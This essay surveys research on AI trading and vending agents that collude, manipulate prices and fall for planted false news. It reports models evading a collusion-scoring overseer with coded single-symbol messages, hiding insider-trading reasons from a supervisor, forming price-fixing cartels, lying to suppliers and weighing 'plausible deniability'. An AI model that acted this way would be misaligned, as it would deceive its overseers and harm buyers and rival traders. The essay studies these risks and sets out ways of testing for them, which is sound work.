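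Agrawal and colleagues treat any price above $90 as above the competitive level, since $90 is halfway between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' valuation of $100. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, supply equals demand at any price in that range, so a price of $96 doesn't prove collusion by itself. The condition without messages is a better baseline because it shows how the same models trade when they can't communicate.

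The sellers who could talk also earned less on average, although these ranges overlap too. Dividing total profit by profit per lot suggests that they sold roughly 43 lots, compared with about 79 for the sellers who couldn't talk. By this rough estimate, the buyers' total gain fell from about $980 to $410. The average price rose by less than $3, so most of the loss came from the drop in trades. A test that treated only higher profits as evidence of manipulation would have missed this harm to buyers.

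Restricting communication reduced coordination without ending it. Once the overseer gave the sellers' messages its highest collusion score, the sellers could send only five characters at a time. Some then sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow, which other sellers could read as a suggestion to lower prices. One seller planned a message that would sound open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

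In a 2023 experiment, Apollo Research gave GPT-4 the role of a stock trader. The model received a confidential tip, traded on it although management disapproved of insider trading, and hid the reason from its supervisor. Nobody had told it to trade on the tip or to hide its reason. According to Agrawal and colleagues, both became more common under pressure. Insider trading isn't manipulation in the sense used here, since the information is true, but an agent that hides its reasons would also make manipulation harder to investigate.

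#### Thirteen models in the same auction

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* compares 13 models in a smaller auction, with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The agents had to maximize cumulative profit and could use a chat channel, but their instructions didn't mention coordination. A separate model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 was at 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39%.

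Some of the messages are strong evidence of collusion. Agents proposed minimum prices, told rivals not to undercut them and took turns winning the best trades. But the instructions also called each agent purely "an execution algorithm" and said that another system handled risk checks, which may have led models to assume that they were not responsible for complying with the law.

Some high scores may also reflect ordinary bargaining rather than collusion. When the experimenters stopped sellers from talking to each other, some sellers agreed on prices with individual buyers, and o3 rated these deals 9 or 10. Such private deals hurt rival traders, and many exchanges restrict them, but in most everyday markets a buyer and a seller are free to agree on a price. The scores are based on conversations and don't show whether prices rose above those in a matching auction without chat.

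### Rival vending machines

The system cards of recent models also include results on price-fixing. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model handles stock, prices and negotiations with suppliers. In a competitive version called Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

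The instructions tell each model to maximize its profits relative to its rivals' and warn that only the most profitable agents will keep operating after a year. The instructions don't suggest collusion, but the threat of being shut down puts much more pressure on the models than a propensity test should.

Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, still joined cartels but less than earlier models did. In June, Anthropic included Andon's results for Claude Fable 5 in the model's system card and described them as a partial regression. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted lower prices. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices.

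Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished behind both models despite colluding. In Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

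Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to propose a deal. Even allowing for this, its rate of collusive emails was more than twice as high.

Andon tested Claude Opus 5 in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes, took part in price coordination and broke 11 truces, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Kimi. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then immediately broke the truce by cutting its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). If customers always chose the cheapest of three machines, this could triple Sol's sales while reducing its margin from 65 cents to 64.

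The stated goal may explain some of these betrayals. A stable cartel raises every member's profit, so it does little for an agent that has to earn more than the others. Such an agent gains much more by agreeing to a minimum price and then undercutting it. A tester could change the goal to total profit and see whether the models then kept their agreements, an outcome that would be worse for customers.

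### When the trading agent is the victim

An AI trading agent can also be the target of manipulation. In 2013, attackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to publish a false report that briefly drove down share prices. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) notes that human traders had about three minutes to question the report, while a language-model agent can read a story and trade on it by itself almost immediately.

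The researchers planted false news in material that trading agents read. The agents tended to respond to superficial signs of credibility instead of checking the evidence. Whether the false news worked also depended on what an agent was about to do. One kind worked 91% of the time when the agent was about to hold its position but only 12% when it was about to buy, so an average success rate could be misleading.

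In this experiment, the researchers did the manipulating and tested how well the agent resisted. Fooling one agent may hardly move the price, but the danger grows if many firms use similar models, which Lopez-Lira warns may respond to the same event in the same way. A paired-run test could vary the share of traders that use one model and measure how far the same false story moves the price each time.

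The same researchers had earlier reviewed 15 academic designs for trading systems. None of the designs both verified where a news item came from and compared it with other outlets' coverage.

### Who intended to manipulate?

Honest traders often cancel orders, and the US ban on spoofing distinguishes them from spoofers by their intent when placing the order. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies more on effects. An order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, but traders have a defense if they show that they had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. Criminal penalties under EU rules generally require intent.

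Joe Hall, a lawyer quoted in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), argues that the law on manipulation has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". This assumption is hard to apply to AI agents. In Byrd's experiment, the operator wanted only profit, the trading agent chose two numbers without being given their meaning, and the language model wrote a post in the mood it was given. If the posts misled other traders, it is unclear who intended it.

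Price-fixing raises a similar problem, because US competition law generally requires an agreement. The vending-machine models made explicit agreements by email. Agents that learn to punish each other's price cuts may achieve the same result without an agreement.

Testers could use three kinds of evidence in place of intent.

An agent's **instructions** are the easiest evidence of intent to check. If a company tells its agent to pump a share, as Lopez-Lira told the influencers, the company's intent is clear. An innocent instruction proves less, since both of Byrd's learning agents had only a reward to maximize. But the operator's responsibility depends partly on whether anyone had warned that such an instruction could lead to manipulation.

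In its written reasoning, Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". A human trader who wrote that would be in serious legal trouble. But the model also reasoned that its customers weren't real, so the record doesn't show how it would treat real ones. It refused to commit insurance fraud, and Andon speculates that what it refuses to do may depend on how easily others could detect it.

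An agent's written reasoning can also reveal a hidden purpose behind a true statement. Lopez-Lira's influencer agents correctly said that $30.80 was too high, but one wrote privately that it wanted to drive the price down. A follower agent wrote that it wanted to encourage buying and raise the price, although nobody had assigned it to manipulate the market. Agents like the ones Byrd trained leave no written reasoning to check, and a language model's written reasoning may omit the real cause of its behaviour.

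One way to test for manipulation is to remove what the agent could gain from it and see whether its behaviour changes. Suppose an agent that has shares to sell cancels 95% of its large buy orders just before anyone can trade against them. The tester runs the same market again, but gives the agent nothing to sell. If the cancellation rate falls to 30%, the orders probably served to raise the selling price. If it stays at 95%, the agent may just be updating its offers as the market moves, as market makers do.

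I give the last of the three the most weight because it doesn't depend on what the agent writes about itself. It shows the behaviour's purpose, which is enough for a developer deciding whether to release an agent. A court might still want to know whether a person foresaw the manipulation and could have prevented it.

Regulators were concerned about this before language-model traders became common. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, which Goldstein co-wrote, recounts warnings from the US Securities and Exchange Commission under former chair Gary Gensler that trading algorithms might learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. More recently, central banks have taken an interest. Goldstein wrote the 2026 paper for a European Central Bank forum, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, has a project called Logos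 to observe language-model agents in a simulated market. According to BIS's *Project Logos*, the researchers want to find out what makes agents act alike, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. The project plans to produce a simulator, an experimental framework and observations of the agents, but not a legal standard for a model's intent.

### Easier to measure, still hard to detect

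Market tests have a much clearer outcome than tests of influence campaigns. A price is a single number, and in a simulation the tester can compare it with the correct price, which isn't possible with a voter's opinion.

The price still depends on how the background traders behave, a weakness that market tests share with simulated social networks. Byrd built the second trading agent to be open to manipulation, because otherwise there would have been nothing to test. He suggests replacing it with one that learns, which might start to ignore the social media feed once the posts became too misleading. Lopez-Lira's four followers were also more gullible than many real investors. Both experiments show how manipulation could work, but not how large the effect would be on a real exchange.

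Manipulation is hard to detect even though an exchange can see every order and the account behind it, which is more than most investigators of fake accounts can see. The orders of a spoofer and a busy market maker can look much alike, and because manipulators are rare among honest traders, most alerts from even an accurate detector would be false. In a pump and dump, the orders may look entirely normal because the deception takes place on social media. An exchange would have to connect an anonymous post to a trading account, and an operator can keep the two separate.

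Speed makes manipulation by AI trading agents more damaging. The scholar Lin, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, warns of threats that are "too fast to stop" and "too opaque to understand". A surveillance team that finds a spoofer a week later can help punish the operator, but other traders will already have lost money.

Testers could measure how well surveillance staff detect manipulation by adapting the planted-campaign test, giving staff order records and public posts from simulated markets instead of social media archives. None of the experiments described here included such a test. Agrawal and colleagues' overseer came closest, but it read the sellers' messages, which a real exchange may never see.

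### No threshold for markets

No major developer appears to publish a capability threshold for market manipulation. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 lists a test of influence campaigns but none of market manipulation. The card for Fable 5 covers the vending-machine results in its alignment assessment, so they count as evidence of how the model tends to behave and have no threshold for triggering stronger precautions.

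Existing thresholds fit markets badly. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires a model to build trust and change beliefs for the long term, but a pump and dump only needs to fool people for an hour. Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation could cover a severe financial case, since it concerns changes in belief and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It would be harder to apply to spoofing aimed at other programs, which doesn't require anyone to believe anything.

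A market threshold could be more precise than either. For example, a developer could take stronger precautions once a model can, in half of its attempts, push a simulated price 5% away from its fundamental value for an hour without an experienced surveillance team identifying it. The developer would also have to publish the mix of background traders, because a model that easily reaches the threshold in a market full of gullible followers might never reach it in one full of value investors.
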